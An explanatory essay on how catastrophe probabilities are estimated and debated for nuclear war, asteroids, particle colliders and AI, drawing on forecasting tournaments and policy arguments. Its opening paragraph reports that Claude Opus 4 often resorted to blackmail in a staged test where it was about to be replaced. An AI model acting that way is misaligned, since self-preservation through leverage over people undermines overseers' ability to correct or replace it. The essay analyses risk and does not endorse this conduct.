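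AI resembles nuclear war most in having documented early steps towards disaster. In 2025, for example, Anthropic reported that its model Claude Opus 4 often resorted to blackmail in a staged test where engineers were about to replace it. Such a test is more like a war game than a real crisis such as the Cuban missile crisis. Hellman thinks that war games can help estimate the probability of steps that have never happened, though both players and AI models may behave differently when nothing is at stake.

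Laplace's rule is even less suitable for AI than for nuclear war. A missile that has stood in its silo for decades poses a similar technical risk from one year to the next, even if politics changes. AI changes much faster as training compute grows, and new models can do things their predecessors couldn't. A year without an AI catastrophe is therefore weaker evidence about the following year than a year without nuclear war is.

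## Asteroid impacts and particle colliders

Researchers know far more about the chance of an asteroid impact than about the chance of nuclear war, because they can count asteroids and calculate their paths. Physicists who had to judge whether a particle collider could destroy the Earth had no comparable data on frequency, so they relied on an argument. A tiny probability estimated this way is unreliable if the argument is flawed.

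### How often asteroids hit the Earth

An asteroid 140 metres wide could devastate a region. Astronomers have never seen one that large hit the Earth, so they estimate how many there are and how likely each one is to hit.

Nugent, Andersen and colleagues (2025), in *Placing the Near-Earth Object Impact Probability in Context*, simulated 5 million asteroids on realistic orbits for 150 years. Three hit the Earth, so the yearly chance for each asteroid is

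3/(5,000,000 × 150) = 4 × 10⁻⁹

By mid-2023 astronomers had found about 10,500 asteroids of this size. Three studies of what the surveys miss estimate that this was 38 to 55% of the total. The average, 46%, implies about 22,800 asteroids in all and an impact every 11,000 years. That interval is based on only three hits, and one more or one fewer would have changed it to about 8,000 or 17,000 years. A more detailed model, *NEOMOD 3* (2024), estimates an impact about every 20,000 years for asteroids of this size and every 640,000 years for those more than a kilometre wide.

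The estimates have been fairly stable. In 1958 the astronomer Ernst Öpik estimated one impact about every 22,000 years, although astronomers then knew of very few such asteroids. Later estimates range from one every 2,000 years to one every 100,000.

Craters provide a separate check, especially on the Moon, where no weather wears them away. The crater rate implied by *NEOMOD 3* falls roughly between two earlier estimates based on crater counts. But inferring an asteroid's size from its crater is difficult. *Asteroids Impacting the Solar System Planets and the Moon. II* (Cheng and Scolnic, 2026) estimates that a small lunar crater is 17 to 44 times as wide as the asteroid that made it. Because small asteroids are so much more common than large ones, that range alone changes the inferred impact rate about ninefold.

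The rate of small asteroid impacts is uncertain even with direct observations. Records of explosions in the atmosphere suggest that an asteroid more than 10 metres wide arrives every 2 to 14 years, which Cheng and Scolnic find is 2.2 to 21 times as often as their model predicts. Nobody has fully explained the gap. Estimates of asteroid frequencies are much better founded than nuclear ones, but they can still be several times too high or too low.

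### From a frequency to a date

Once astronomers have found an asteroid, they can use the laws of motion to calculate whether and when it will hit. They have found twelve small asteroids between 2 and 20 hours before impact. Cheng and Scolnic (2026), in *Asteroids Impacting the Solar System Planets and the Moon. III*, recalculated the impact times from the recorded orbits and were typically wrong by about 8 minutes. Astronomers had a much longer warning for the comet Shoemaker–Levy 9, which they discovered in March 1993. Within two months they recognised that it would hit Jupiter, and they watched it do so in July 1994.

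Even though astronomers know the mechanism, they can't extrapolate an orbit forever, because small measurement errors grow over time, especially when an asteroid repeatedly passes close to a planet. On its best-fitting orbit, one small asteroid, 2022 KG1, hits the Earth in about 260 years. But astronomers observed the asteroid for only seven days, so Cheng and Scolnic don't treat the date as reliable.

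Astronomers can predict an impact date only for an asteroid they have already found. Congress told NASA to find 90% of near-Earth asteroids at least 140 metres wide by 2020. By April 2025 it had found about 45%, according to the NASA Office of Inspector General's *NASA’s Implementation and Management of Its Planetary Defense Strategy* (2025). In July 2019 astronomers discovered an asteroid 60 to 130 metres wide on the day it passed well inside the Moon's orbit.

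None of the larger asteroids found so far has a meaningful chance of hitting the Earth, so almost all the remaining risk comes from those not yet found. Surveys have thus roughly halved the estimated risk by providing information, without changing any asteroid's path.

### Why the probability for 2024 YR4 rose and then collapsed

On 27 December 2024 astronomers using a telescope in Chile discovered 2024 YR4, an asteroid about 60 metres wide. Automated systems soon found that it might hit the Earth on 22 December 2032. The probability of impact passed 1% in late January and reached 3.1% on 18 February. NASA's *Latest Calculations Conclude Asteroid 2024 YR4 Now Poses No Significant Threat* (2025) describes this as the highest probability the agency had recorded for an object of that size or larger. The probability fell to 1.5% the next day, then to 0.28%, and by 24 February it was 0.004%.

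The asteroid was on the same path throughout. The planetary scientist Richard Binzel told CNN, as Smithsonian magazine reported, that an asteroid either hits or misses, and any probability in between describes our uncertainty. Astronomers calculate the region where the asteroid could be on the date in question, and the impact probability is the share of those possible positions that would mean a hit. Georgia Tech's *How Do Scientists Calculate the Probability That an Asteroid Could Hit Earth?* (2025) explains that better observations shrink the region. The Earth then takes up a growing share of it, so the impact probability rises, until the region no longer includes the Earth and the probability drops to almost zero.

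The same asteroid's later chance of hitting the Moon is a numerical example of this. In *JWST Observations of Asteroid 2024 YR4 Rule Out a 2032 Lunar Impact*, de Wit, Rivkin and colleagues (2026) measure its predicted position along a line. The asteroid would hit the Moon only if its position fell within a 2,630 km stretch of that line. In 2025, the middle of that stretch was about 9,800 km from the best estimate, which had a standard deviation of 23,000 km. A normal distribution with these values gives a 4.2% chance of impact, close to the official 4.3%. The table shows how that chance would change if the best estimate stayed the same while the standard deviation kept halving.

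| Standard deviation (km) | Chance of hitting the Moon |
|---|---|
| 46,000 | 2.2% |
| 23,000 | 4.2% |
| 11,500 | 6.3% |
| 5,750 | 4.3% |
| 2,875 | 0.15% |
| 1,438 | almost 0 |

In February 2026 astronomers used the James Webb Space Telescope to cut the standard deviation to 720 km in one step. They now expect the asteroid to pass 22,900 km from the Moon's centre, give or take 800 km. De Wit and colleagues rule out a lunar impact in 2032 and any impact on Earth for the next 100 years. NASA (2026) attributes the change to better precision, not a shift in the orbit.

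Of every 100 asteroids given a 3% chance of impact, about 97 should miss, so it would be a mistake to call the 3% forecast a false alarm. ESA's *Asteroid 2024 YR4 no longer poses significant impact risk* (2025) says impact probabilities often rise before they drop to zero. But nobody can know in advance that a particular one will rise. If astronomers had been sure when the figure was 1% that it would reach 3%, they should have said 3% already. If the probabilities are accurate, at most a third of the asteroids that reach 1% will ever reach 3%.

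There have been too few cases to check this directly. The closest precedent is Apophis, a much larger asteroid whose impact probability reached almost 3% in late 2004. That alert lasted only days, until astronomers found Apophis in images taken three months before its discovery (Micheli, Devogèle and colleagues, 2026, *Astrometric follow-up of near-Earth asteroid 2024 YR4*). Confidence in the 3% for 2024 YR4 therefore comes mainly from the physics and from checks on predicted positions. When astronomers found 2024 YR4 again in 2026, it was half a standard deviation from its predicted position.

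Forecasts of an asteroid's orbit improve with more observations because the same physical laws continue to govern its motion. The dates in *AI 2027* have also moved with new data, but no known law would make them converge.

### The argument that colliders are safe

The Large Hadron Collider (LHC), which opened near Geneva in 2008, accelerates protons to almost the speed of light and smashes them together. Some people feared that it would create a microscopic black hole that would swallow the Earth, or a "strangelet", a clump of exotic matter that would convert ordinary matter into more of itself.

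Physicists answered that cosmic rays, fast particles from space, have been causing the same kind of collisions for billions of years by hitting the Earth, the Moon and the stars. A cosmic-ray proton needs about 10¹⁷ electronvolts to match a collision at the LHC, and detectors have recorded cosmic rays with more than a thousand times that energy. Since the Earth and Moon are still here, such collisions are apparently harmless.

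However, this argument has a gap. When a cosmic ray hits a particle at rest, anything the collision produces keeps moving very fast and might pass straight through the Earth, whereas a head-on collision between two protons in the LHC could produce something slow enough to stay inside it.

Steven Giddings and Michelangelo Mangano addressed this gap for black holes in 2008. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, describe their case as three lines of defence:

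- Several physical theories imply that a microscopic black hole would evaporate almost at once.
- If it didn't evaporate, it would probably keep an electric charge. Charged black holes made by cosmic rays would have slowed down and stopped inside the Earth, so the Earth's survival would show that they are harmless.
- If black holes were both stable and neutral, cosmic rays would also create them in white dwarfs and neutron stars, which are dense enough to stop them. Black holes that could eat the Earth quickly would have destroyed these stars long before they reached the ages astronomers observe. Black holes that ate more slowly would need longer than the Earth's natural lifetime.

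The third defence also avoids most of the survivorship problem that affects the nuclear record. We would still be here even if black holes had destroyed distant white dwarfs, so the survival of those stars is evidence of safety. Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom pointed out the survivorship problem in 2005, when an earlier American collider had already been running for five years on a safety case that overlooked it.

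Giddings and Mangano concluded that there was no significant risk, but didn't give a probability. According to *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017), Mangano mentioned figures below 10⁻⁴⁰ in a talk at Oxford.

### Allowing for a flaw in the argument

Ord and colleagues object that a figure like this is the probability of disaster only if the argument behind it is sound. If X is the disaster and A means that the argument is sound, then

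P(X) = P(X given A) × P(A) + P(X given not A) × P(not A)

Suppose a safety report gives the risk of disaster as one in a billion, but there is a 1 in 10,000 chance that its argument has a serious flaw, and a 1 in 1,000 chance of disaster if it does. The possibility of a flaw adds 1/10,000 × 1/1,000, or one in ten million, to the risk. The total is about a hundred times the reported figure. With 6.5 billion people at risk, as there were when Ord and colleagues wrote, expected deaths rise from 6.5 to about 650.

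A 1 in 10,000 chance that the report contains a flaw is a low estimate. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that between 0.1% and 1% of biomedical papers would be retracted if every journal received as much scrutiny as the top journals do. Physicists make large mistakes too. In 1954, American weapons designers expected a hydrogen bomb to yield 4 to 8 megatons, but it yielded 15 because their model left out a reaction involving one form of lithium.

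The formula's weak point is the risk if the safety argument is flawed, which Ord and colleagues admit is very hard to estimate. If that risk were also one in a billion, the total would stay at one in a billion. A mistake in a safety argument removes a reason for confidence without creating a danger. The LHC would still have to make a black hole to destroy the Earth, and experiments there have looked for black holes and found none. The formula shows that nobody could justify a figure like 10⁻⁴⁰ from the safety argument alone, but it doesn't show that the LHC was dangerous.

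Critics also worry that this reasoning would rule out every action, since nobody can prove that dropping a pencil won't end the world. Ord and colleagues reply that without any plausible mechanism, not dropping the pencil is just as likely to end it, so the two risks cancel out. This reply doesn't apply to colliders, because people had proposed specific mechanisms for how they might cause a disaster.

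Independent arguments reduce the problem. If two arguments each have a 1 in 10,000 chance of a flaw and their flaws are unrelated, the chance that both are flawed is 1 in 100 million. In the example, that would bring the total risk back to about one in a billion. Giddings and Mangano's case is stronger for having three defences, although these share some physics and so are not fully independent.

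Extreme asteroid forecasts need the same caution. The 2026 orbit puts the nearest lunar impact about 28 standard deviations from the best estimate. Under a normal distribution, the chance of impact would be less than one in 10¹⁷⁰, but astronomers are much more likely than that to have mismeasured the images. To guard against such errors, de Wit and colleagues had three groups measure the asteroid's position with different methods.

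The correction can also lower an estimate. Ord and colleagues note that when an argument implies disaster is almost certain, doubt about the argument reduces the estimated probability of disaster. The last row of the table illustrates this with invented figures.

| Claim | Risk if sound | Chance of a flaw | Risk if flawed | Total risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A collider is safe | 1 in a billion | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 1,000 | about 1 in 10 million |
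| An asteroid might hit | 3% | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 1,000 | 3% |
| Disaster is nearly certain | 99% | 20% | 5% | 80% |

Von Foerster's margin of 5.5 years was valid only if his argument was sound. The same is true of a forecast that gives a 90% chance of superintelligence by some date if a trend continues. If the forecast has a flaw, its 90% is unsupported. The chance of superintelligence by that date then depends on the other evidence, and isn't necessarily small.

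## The 2023 statement that ranked AI with pandemics and nuclear war

On 30 May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit, published a one-sentence statement signed by hundreds of AI experts and public figures. The signatories declared that reducing the risk of extinction from AI "should be a global priority" alongside other large risks "such as pandemics and nuclear war". They gave no evidence or probability, so readers need evidence from elsewhere to judge whether the comparison is fair.

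According to the Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023), the signatories included Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, the two most cited computer scientists, and the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. Nobody from Meta's leadership signed. The Center for AI Safety's *Statement on AI Risk* also lists experts on the older dangers, such as Martin Hellman, who estimated the risk of nuclear war, and Alan Robock, who modelled nuclear winter. The organisers wanted to show how many experts took AI's most severe risks seriously, and they succeeded. But we can't tell from a signature how likely the signer thinks the disaster is, or why.

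Politicians took up the sentence quickly. Von der Leyen (2023), in *2023 State of the Union Address*, quoted it to the European Parliament and proposed an international body for AI modelled on the IPCC. Sunak (2023), in *Prime Minister's speech on AI*, quoted it a month later. He told the British public not to lose sleep over the risk and said some experts thought it would never happen. But he said leaders had to act "however uncertain and unlikely these risks are", because the consequences would be so serious. He announced an AI Safety Institute to test new models and declined to rush into regulation. On 1 November 2023, 28 countries and governments, including the United States and China, announced the Bletchley Declaration. ITPro's *Bletchley Declaration draws cautious approval* quotes it as recognising a potential for "serious, even catastrophic, harm".

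Governments agreed less in 2026. That September, a former Anthropic researcher issued a new extinction warning, which other researchers backed and the Pentagon rejected, according to *The AI extinction warning that split Silicon Valley* (Constantin, 2026). President Trump said he had no concerns about extinction, in a week when American lawmakers and the European Union were calling for limits on AI (Constantin, 2026, *Trump waves off AI extinction fears, EU wants global rules*). Britain's AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, urged countries to "harden and build defenses" (Ahmed, 2026, *U.K.'s AI lead calls for countries to ‘harden and build defenses’*).

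### Three readings of the comparison

Putting AI "alongside" nuclear war could mean that an AI disaster would be as bad, that it is as likely, or that it deserves equal attention from governments. The signatories endorsed only something like the third claim, and only loosely, since people can list several priorities without ranking them. The Center for AI Safety went further in its press release headline, which put the risk of extinction from AI "on Scale with Nuclear War".

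Sunak called the outcome unlikely but accepted that it would be terrible and deserved money and attention. In October 2026, a Lancet study similarly treated AI misuse and nuclear war as extinction threats with a low likelihood, according to Common Dreams' *'Malicious Use' of AI, Nuclear War Pose Extinction Threat to Humanity* (2026).

Two risks can deserve equal priority in policy even if they differ in severity or probability. Priority depends on how much good an extra pound or researcher would do, which depends on how much others are already spending and whether anyone knows how to reduce the risk.

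### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

The most thorough attempt to quantify both dangers ran from June to October 2022, the year before the statement. The Forecasting Research Institute brought together 89 superforecasters and 80 experts, most of whom specialised in AI, nuclear weapons, pandemics or extinction risk in general. Participants made forecasts, discussed them in teams over four stages and wrote down their reasons. The organisers paid bonuses for persuasive arguments and, because forecasts for 2100 cannot be checked soon enough to reward accuracy, also rewarded participants for predicting one another's long-range forecasts, a method called reciprocal scoring.

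The table shows the median forecasts for 2100. The specialists are about 30 AI experts for the AI questions and 13 nuclear experts for the nuclear ones. The AI figures come from a summary that Hadshar wrote with the Forecasting Research Institute, and the nuclear ones from the institute's *What do XPT forecasts tell us about nuclear risk*. "Extinction" includes any fall in the population below 5,000.

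| Outcome by 2100 | Superforecasters | Specialists |
|---|---|---|
| AI kills more than 10% of people within five years | 2.13% | 12% |
| Nuclear weapons kill more than 10% within five years | 4% | 8% |
| AI causes extinction | 0.38% | 3% |
| Nuclear weapons cause extinction | 0.074% | 0.55% |

These figures don't support reading the statement as a claim that the two risks are equally likely. Superforecasters thought nuclear weapons were about twice as likely as AI to kill a tenth of humanity, while the specialists thought AI was more likely to do so. Both groups thought AI was about five times as likely as nuclear weapons to cause extinction.

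Dividing the extinction figures by the catastrophe figures gives a rough idea of how severe participants expected a catastrophe to be. For nuclear weapons, the implied chance that a catastrophe would end in extinction was about 2% for superforecasters and 7% for specialists. For AI, it was 18% and 25%. Participants pointed out that a nuclear war would probably spare much of the Southern Hemisphere and many remote islands. Some thought that an AI system might pursue survivors deliberately or make the planet uninhabitable, though others doubted it would make the effort.

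The third reading has better support. Both groups gave AI the largest share when asked how to divide an extra $10,000 or the time of 100 new researchers among the risks. When superforecasters were asked to divide $50 billion in a world that was spending nothing on any of the risks, their final allocation gave the most to nuclear risk and the second most to AI. They apparently thought that nuclear war deserved more money in total, but that AI was more neglected.

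### Why the groups did not converge

The tournament would have been more informative if discussion had brought the two groups' views closer. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, report that neither group materially changed the other's views in four months. They suspect that participants looked for evidence that confirmed what they already believed, since a wrong forecast for 2100 would not embarrass anyone soon.

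The experts were also an unusual sample. About 42% of them had attended an effective altruism meetup, compared with 9% of superforecasters. Many people in that movement regard AI as a leading threat to humanity. Readers who commented on the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* noted this and added that 51% of the experts dropped out, compared with 19% of superforecasters. The experts who stayed may have been those who found the subject most pressing. Participants who commented there also criticized the format because a reply to a written argument could take more than a week.

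Reciprocal scoring, which rates forecasters on how well they predict others' answers, favoured the sceptics. The top fifth of superforecasters put the risk of extinction from AI by 2100 at 0.088%, and the top fifth of AI experts put it at 0.24%. But that group of experts had only five people. Superforecasters also scored better mainly because they were good at predicting one another, which might only show that they had talked to one another a lot.

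Some short-range questions have since tested the forecasts more directly. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* covers 38 of the 172 questions. Superforecasters and experts both underestimated AI progress. On three language-model benchmarks and the date of a gold-medal score at the International Mathematical Olympiad, superforecasters had given the actual outcomes an average probability of 9.7% and experts 24.6%. AI systems reached the gold standard in July 2025, which superforecasters had given a 2.3% chance and experts 8.6%.

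Both groups also made the opposite mistake about green technology, expecting machines to capture at least 0.3 million tonnes of carbon dioxide a year from the air by 2024, about thirty times the actual amount. Across all 38 questions, the groups were about equally accurate, and the typical participant in either group failed to beat a simple formula that extended the current trend. The formula had an advantage because many questions were about things that change slowly. Later forecasts of AI benchmarks were better. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* found that the median forecast was close on four of five benchmarks and 20 percentage points too low on the fifth, partly because some forecasters hadn't extrapolated the existing trend.

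The experts' better record on AI progress doesn't show that they were right about extinction. Accuracy on the resolved questions was almost uncorrelated with people's views on any long-term risk. When participants in the follow-up survey had to assume that artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can fully replace human labour, would arrive by 2070, the superforecasters' median for extinction by 2100 rose from 0.225% to 1%, and the experts' from 2% to 6%. The two groups still differed by a factor of six under that assumption, so most of their disagreement was about what such AI would do, which no benchmark had tested.

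The Forecasting Research Institute has since surveyed a different panel. In its *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026), the median expert gave a 2% chance that AI would kill more than a tenth of humanity by 2100 if progress to 2030 was slow, and a 10% chance if it was rapid. These forecasters may still expect progress to be slower than it is. In April and May 2026, the median expert predicted that the best AI model at the end of the year would have an 80% time horizon of 3.4 hours on METR's tasks. METR published a figure of 3.1 hours before the survey closed, according to the institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026).

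### The case for ignoring the probabilities

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor think governments should disregard all such probabilities. In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024), they argue that a forecaster can justify a probability to a sceptic in only three ways, and that none of them works for existential risk from AI.

An inductive estimate is based on how often similar events have happened in the past. Insurers can price car insurance because they have records of millions of similar drivers. The possible comparisons for AI, such as the extinction of animal species or the industrial revolution, provide no evidence about whether people will build superintelligent AI and lose control of it.

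A deductive estimate comes from a reliable model of the process. Narayanan and Kapoor accept such estimates for asteroid impacts, because physics connects the many small impacts people have observed with the large ones they haven't. For AI, they find only models of when it might arrive, which are based on shaky comparisons with the brain, and no models of whether people would lose control of it.

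That leaves subjective estimates, which they call "feelings dressed up as numbers". A quarter of the tournament's AI experts put the risk of extinction at 12% or more, while a quarter of superforecasters gave a figure too small to see on the chart. Participants' written explanations contained hardly any quantitative models.

Narayanan and Kapoor argue that no track record could reveal a forecaster's habit of exaggerating rare dangers, even if a good record might otherwise make up for a missing explanation. They imagine two forecasters who always know the true probability, one of whom never gives a figure below 1%. Under one common scoring rule, it would take about a hundred million forecasts to tell which of them is better.

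That calculation proves less than it seems, because the two imaginary forecasters answer different questions, and few of those are about rare events. If both answered the same questions, about 100,000 would be enough, or roughly 1,000 if every question was about an event with a probability below 1%. So researchers could find out who exaggerates ordinary rare dangers. The more important half of the objection would remain, because they still couldn't be sure that the same people exaggerate the risk from AI.

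Narayanan and Kapoor's objection is political. They argue that a government that limits people's freedom owes them reasons, and that "some forecasters feel that it's 3%" isn't a reason. They don't object to putting probabilities on unique events as such. Doom Debates' *P(Doom) Estimates Shouldn't Inform Policy??* (2024) accuses them of misunderstanding Bayesian reasoning, in which a probability is a degree of belief and needs no record of past cases. This largely misses their point, because someone can coherently hold a belief of 3% without giving anyone else a reason to share it.

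Hickman (2024) makes a better reply in *A case for nuanced risk assessment*, arguing that numerical forecasts, unlike vague warnings, let the public see who is repeatedly right about AI, and that they can be used alongside scenarios. But Narayanan and Kapoor already accept forecasts of AI milestones, and in the tournament, accuracy on those milestones revealed little about who was right on extinction.

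Narayanan and Kapoor conclude that governments should reject restrictions on AI development, which they say are likely to increase the risk of extinction. One of their readers identified the weakest part of the argument by asking how they can know that if nobody can estimate the risk. Their argument shows that a numerical estimate of the risk can't justify a restriction, but it doesn't show that restrictions are harmful, a claim they promised to defend separately.

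Another reader added that estimates of AI risk have no clear baseline. Climate scientists can project warming with and without new policies. But AI companies try to make their systems controllable regardless of policy, because customers want that, so it's hard to say what "no safety work" would mean or how much difference any policy would make.

### Would this rule out nuclear estimates too?

Narayanan and Kapoor's argument applies to many claims about the probability of nuclear war. The tournament's participants couldn't agree on a reference class. Some counted two hostile uses of nuclear weapons in 77 years, some counted Hiroshima and Nagasaki as one, and some counted none, either because neither attack killed a tenth of humanity or because they set aside the Second World War as exceptional. One team wrote that the choice could change the answer by a factor of ten or more. Another team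 called adjusting for near misses "very subjective".

The Forecasting Research Institute observed less disagreement overall about nuclear risk than about AI risk, and the table partly supports this. The specialists' median probability of a catastrophe killing more than a tenth of humanity was twice the superforecasters' for nuclear weapons and nearly six times theirs for AI. But the ratios for extinction were similar, at about seven for nuclear weapons and eight for AI. Anyone who rejects the AI extinction figures because the forecasters disagree should therefore reject the nuclear ones too.

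Rejecting estimates of the probability of nuclear war does very little to weaken the case for reducing nuclear risk, which can rest on existing warheads, the known effects of explosions and documented close calls. Critics therefore can't dismiss a danger merely because its probability is unreliable. But the fact that nuclear estimates are unreliable too doesn't show that AI is as serious a danger as nuclear war. Defenders of the comparison need evidence about how an AI disaster could happen and how far existing systems have moved toward one.

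### Extreme claims and failed apocalypses

David Thorstad doubts that self-improving AI would keep accelerating, and he argues that the burden of proof lies with those who expect it to. He thinks the claim that machines will quickly become orders of magnitude more intelligent than people is so strong that it needs more than a plausible story to support it.

Bayes' rule shows how much more evidence is needed. The odds of a claim before seeing some evidence, multiplied by how many times likelier that evidence is if the claim is true than if it is false, give the odds afterward. If a claim starts with a probability of 1 in 10,000, evidence that is 100 times likelier if the claim is true raises it to about 1%. The evidence would have to be 10,000 times likelier to make the claim more likely than not.

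Thorstad's demand is therefore fair to make of anyone who confidently predicts a singularity. It is less damaging to the 2023 signatories, who claimed only that there was a risk worth reducing. The starting figure is also open to dispute, because people who see the claim as one more prophecy will start very low, while those who see AI as a new species more capable than ours will start much higher.

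The comparison to prophecy is a common objection. The American preacher William Miller expected the Second Coming in 1844, and the biologist Paul Ehrlich predicted in 1968 that hundreds of millions of people would starve in the following decade. Such predictions have failed so often that a new one deserves suspicion, especially if it comes with a date.

However, this record is a weak argument about small probabilities. By Laplace's rule, 100 failures in a row leave about a 1% chance that the next prediction comes true, which is more than the superforecasters gave for extinction from AI. The record also had to consist entirely of failures, because nobody would be around to record a correct prediction of extinction. Some warnings about smaller disasters have come true, such as epidemiologists' warnings of a pandemic in the years before 2020. And some warnings fail because people act on them.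 Governments agreed in 1987 to phase out the chemicals that were destroying the ozone layer, and the worst forecasts never came true.

### Deciding without a trusted probability

If the probability is unreliable, one approach is to ask how high it would have to be to change the decision. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) does this for AI as a whole, declining to predict the risk of catastrophe and asking how much of it a benevolent planner would accept in exchange for faster economic growth. The same approach works for single measures. If a measure costs C and removes a share r of the risk, and the disaster would cost L, the measure is worth its cost when the risk is above

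p = C/(rL)

The table uses invented costs and effects. It counts only the 8 billion people now alive and values each life at $1 million, so L is $8,000 trillion.

| Measure | Cost | Share of risk removed | Worthwhile if the risk is above |
|---|---|---|---|
| Government testing of AI models | $1 billion | 0.1% | 0.0125% |
| A long pause in AI development | $10 trillion | 10% | 1.25% |

The testing programme passes on both the superforecasters' estimate of 0.38% and the specialists' 3%, so a government can pay for it without settling which is right. The pause passes only on the specialists' figure. Narayanan and Kapoor's objection is strongest for measures like the pause, where the case for accepting a large cost depends on a number that nobody can justify. But r is no better known than the risk, and it could be negative if a measure drove research to less careful developers.

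The precautionary principle can be applied without estimating probabilities. In the moderate form that governments adopted at Rio de Janeiro in 1992, a lack of full scientific certainty is no excuse for postponing cost-effective measures against serious damage. This is sensible, but it doesn't specify which measures are cost-effective. Under a stricter form, nobody may use a technology until its makers have shown it to be safe. The same proof could be demanded for stopping AI, which this form seems to favour, because a pause might delay treatments that would save millions of people. A rule that forbids every option that could lead to disaster may therefore forbid all of them.

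Governments can also look for measures that help under many different estimates of the risk. Narayanan and Kapoor recommend policies that do some good even if the risk is negligible. Stronger cyber defences are one example, because criminals and foreign armies attack networks with or without advanced AI. The reader who challenged them replied that a policy should also be good enough if the risk turns out to be high. That is fair, and the cheapest measures may fall short, since a government could do everything that would be useful without extinction risk and still be badly unprepared if the risk is real.

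The remaining approach is to agree now on what would trigger stronger action later. Under an "if-then" commitment, a developer might promise that if a model can guide a beginner through making a biological weapon, the developer won't release it until certain safeguards work. People who disagree about the probability of disaster can still agree on such a rule, because those who think the danger is imaginary expect the rule never to apply. Whether the commitment works depends on measuring the right ability and getting the warning in time. METR's tasks became too easy for the best models within 14 months, and a developer that measures its own models has a reason to set the threshold high.

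A company and a government have already restricted AI models without an agreed estimate of the risk. Anthropic voluntarily held back its Mythos model, and in June 2026 the American government suspended foreigners' access to two of the company's models. The institute's panel gives a 50% chance that the United States, Britain or the European Union will restrict an AI system's initial release on safety grounds by 2030.

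### Pascal's mugging

Critics often reply to arguments from enormous stakes by calling them Pascal's mugging, a thought experiment that Eliezer Yudkowsky described in 2007. A stranger demands your wallet and threatens to use magic powers to kill a quadrillion people if you refuse. You think there's only a one-in-a-trillion chance that he can. Multiplying the two gives 1,000 expected deaths, so by that arithmetic you should pay. If you lower the probability, he can name a bigger number, and he can always do so faster than you can find reasons to doubt him. A tiny probability of a vast loss then dominates every choice you make. (Weitzman's argument about fat tails has a similar structure, since the value at stake grows faster than the probability shrinks.)

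Narayanan and Kapoor compare the case for prioritising AI risk to Pascal's wager, in which even the slightest chance of an eternity in hell outweighs any earthly sacrifice. They have a point about people who count everyone who might ever live. If the future could hold 10 quadrillion lives, lowering the risk of extinction by one part in a trillion saves 10,000 of them on average, so almost any project that can claim to reduce that risk outranks almost any other project.

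The published estimates aren't that small. Spread evenly over the years to 2100, the superforecasters' 0.38% is about 1 in 20,000 a year and the specialists' 3% is about 1 in 2,600. Guarding against annual risks of roughly this size has precedent, since the Netherlands long built its most important sea dykes to withstand a storm expected once in 10,000 years. *The Economics of p(doom)* reports that the heads of several AI companies have mentioned figures of 10 to 25%.

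The probability that a particular action prevents the disaster is much smaller. If a $1 billion programme lowers the risk by one in a million, it saves on average 8,000 people alive today, at $125,000 each, which rich countries readily pay for road safety or medicine. If it lowers the risk by only one in a billion, it saves eight people at $125 million each, which is a very poor use of the money. Both calculations leave out future generations, so neither relies on the enormous payoffs of a Pascal's mugging, but nobody knows which risk reduction is closer to the truth.

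When the Forecasting Research Institute's survey asked members of the public about extinction in odds, such as 1 in 10,000, instead of percentages, their estimates fell by a factor of about a million. Specialists are probably less easily swayed by the format, because most had thought about the question before. But if their 3% estimate fell by as much, it would be 3 in 100 million, or 240 expected deaths, and the case for making extinction from AI a global priority would depend almost entirely on counting people who don't exist yet.
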